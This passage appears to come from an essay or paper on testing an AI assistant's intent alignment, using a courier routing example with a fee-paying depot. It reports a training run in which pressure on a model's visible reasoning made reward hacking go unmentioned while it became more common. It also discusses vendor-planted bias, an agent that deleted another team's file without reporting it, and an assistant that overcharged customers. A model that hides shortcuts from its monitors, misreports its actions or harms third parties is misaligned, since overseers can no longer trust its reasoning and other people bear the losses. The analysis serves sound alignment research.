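Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), analyzes a small training run in which the training process could see the model's written reasoning and put pressure on it. The run did not contribute to any production model. By the end, the model used words related to hacking 61% less often, while features of its solutions associated with reward hacking had become 26% more common. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

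In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This supports Google's conclusion that training pressure on the reasoning made the model mention shortcuts less often. That pressure did not stop the model from taking them.

These rates determine how much the firm can learn when the assistant doesn't mention the fee. Suppose the firm thinks there is a 50% chance that a detour was for the fee, and the assistant never mentions the fee when a detour is innocent. If the assistant omits the fee from its reasoning in 11.2% of the cases where the fee was the motive, its silence lowers the probability to about 10%. If it omits the fee in 36.4% of those cases, the probability falls only to about 27%. A vendor that penalizes any mention of the fee would therefore make the assistant look better while making its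 reasoning less useful as evidence.

Complete honesty about the reasoning would not solve the whole problem, because a model's text can faithfully record motivated reasoning, as Howe and Carroll point out. If the assistant looks only for arguments in favor of the depot, it may write down every argument it considered and never mention the fee. The firm would find this bias by counting errors or by noticing which arguments were missing.

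### Hard cases for the criterion

The criterion is hard to apply to a bias that comes from training data. Suppose a routing network favors the fee depot because many of the routes it learned from included that depot. Removing the fee would not change the network's routes, so the network is not responding to the vendor's interests. But the vendor may have selected those training routes to earn the fee, and the network's errors would look the same either way.

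Hägele and colleagues divide bias into how far a model departs from its training objective and how far that objective departs from what people intended. A vendor that chooses training routes for the fees they earn creates the second kind, and the network reproduces it faithfully. The firm can apply the direction test to the vendor's choices. Say the vendor trained a separate network for each of 12 cities, and each city has two similar depots, only one of which pays the vendor a fee. If 11 of the networks favor the fee depot, chance is a poor explanation, because 11 or more would do so only about 0.3% of the time if each network were equally likely to favor either depot. Even if the bias began by accident, the vendor is no longer innocent if it learns of the bias and keeps it because it is profitable.

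Other errors seem to favor nobody, such as an assistant's habit of overlooking a tunnel. Under the criterion, these errors don't count as misaligned, however consistent they are. But almost any repeated detour benefits someone, such as the owner of a café along the way, and Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem about planners and rewards implies that a firm that may propose any goal after the fact will always find one that fits. The firm should therefore consider only parties whose interests could have influenced the assistant through its training, instructions or rewards, which excludes the café's owner.

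An agent could also work against its principal without benefiting anyone. The criterion would not detect this, because the average gain to every named party would be zero. Overall accuracy is a better warning sign. If the assistant can time each route correctly but ranks 240 of the 400 pairs wrongly, it is doing much worse than a coin toss. It must be using information about which route is faster to choose the slower one, perhaps because someone reversed a sign in its code.

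Carelessness is more common and harder to classify. Suppose the assistant makes 80 errors because it rarely checks its work, and 40 of them favor the vendor. The errors don't favor the vendor overall, but if the vendor pays for the computing time, skipping checks saves the vendor money on every comparison, including those the assistant gets right. The firm can check whether the assistant is equally careless when the vendor's money is at stake. If it makes errors on 20% of the firm's routes but only 1% of equally difficult calculations of the vendor's invoices, it is taking more care for the vendor than for the firm.

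If the assistant is equally careless about everything and nobody benefits from its mistakes, the criterion gives no sign of another goal. The assistant may still not be trying very hard, which a goal-directedness score could show. Christiano's original comparison was with an assistant who tries as hard as possible, and someone who doesn't care about avoidable mistakes does not fit that description, whatever else they want.

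An agent may also make errors that benefit its principal at other people's expense. In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store did so by deleting a large file that another team was still using, and did not report it. If the courier's assistant miscalculates 40 customer bills and overcharges 31 of them, most of its errors favor the firm. On a narrow view of what H wants, such errors cause H no loss, so the criterion does not count them as errors.

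Whether this view is right depends on what the firm wants. If the firm would refund the money after learning of the mistakes, honest billing is part of what it wants, and each overcharge is a loss to H that the assistant should have avoided. If the firm would rather keep the money, the assistant is serving its principal, and something other than intent alignment, such as consumer law, would have to protect the customers.
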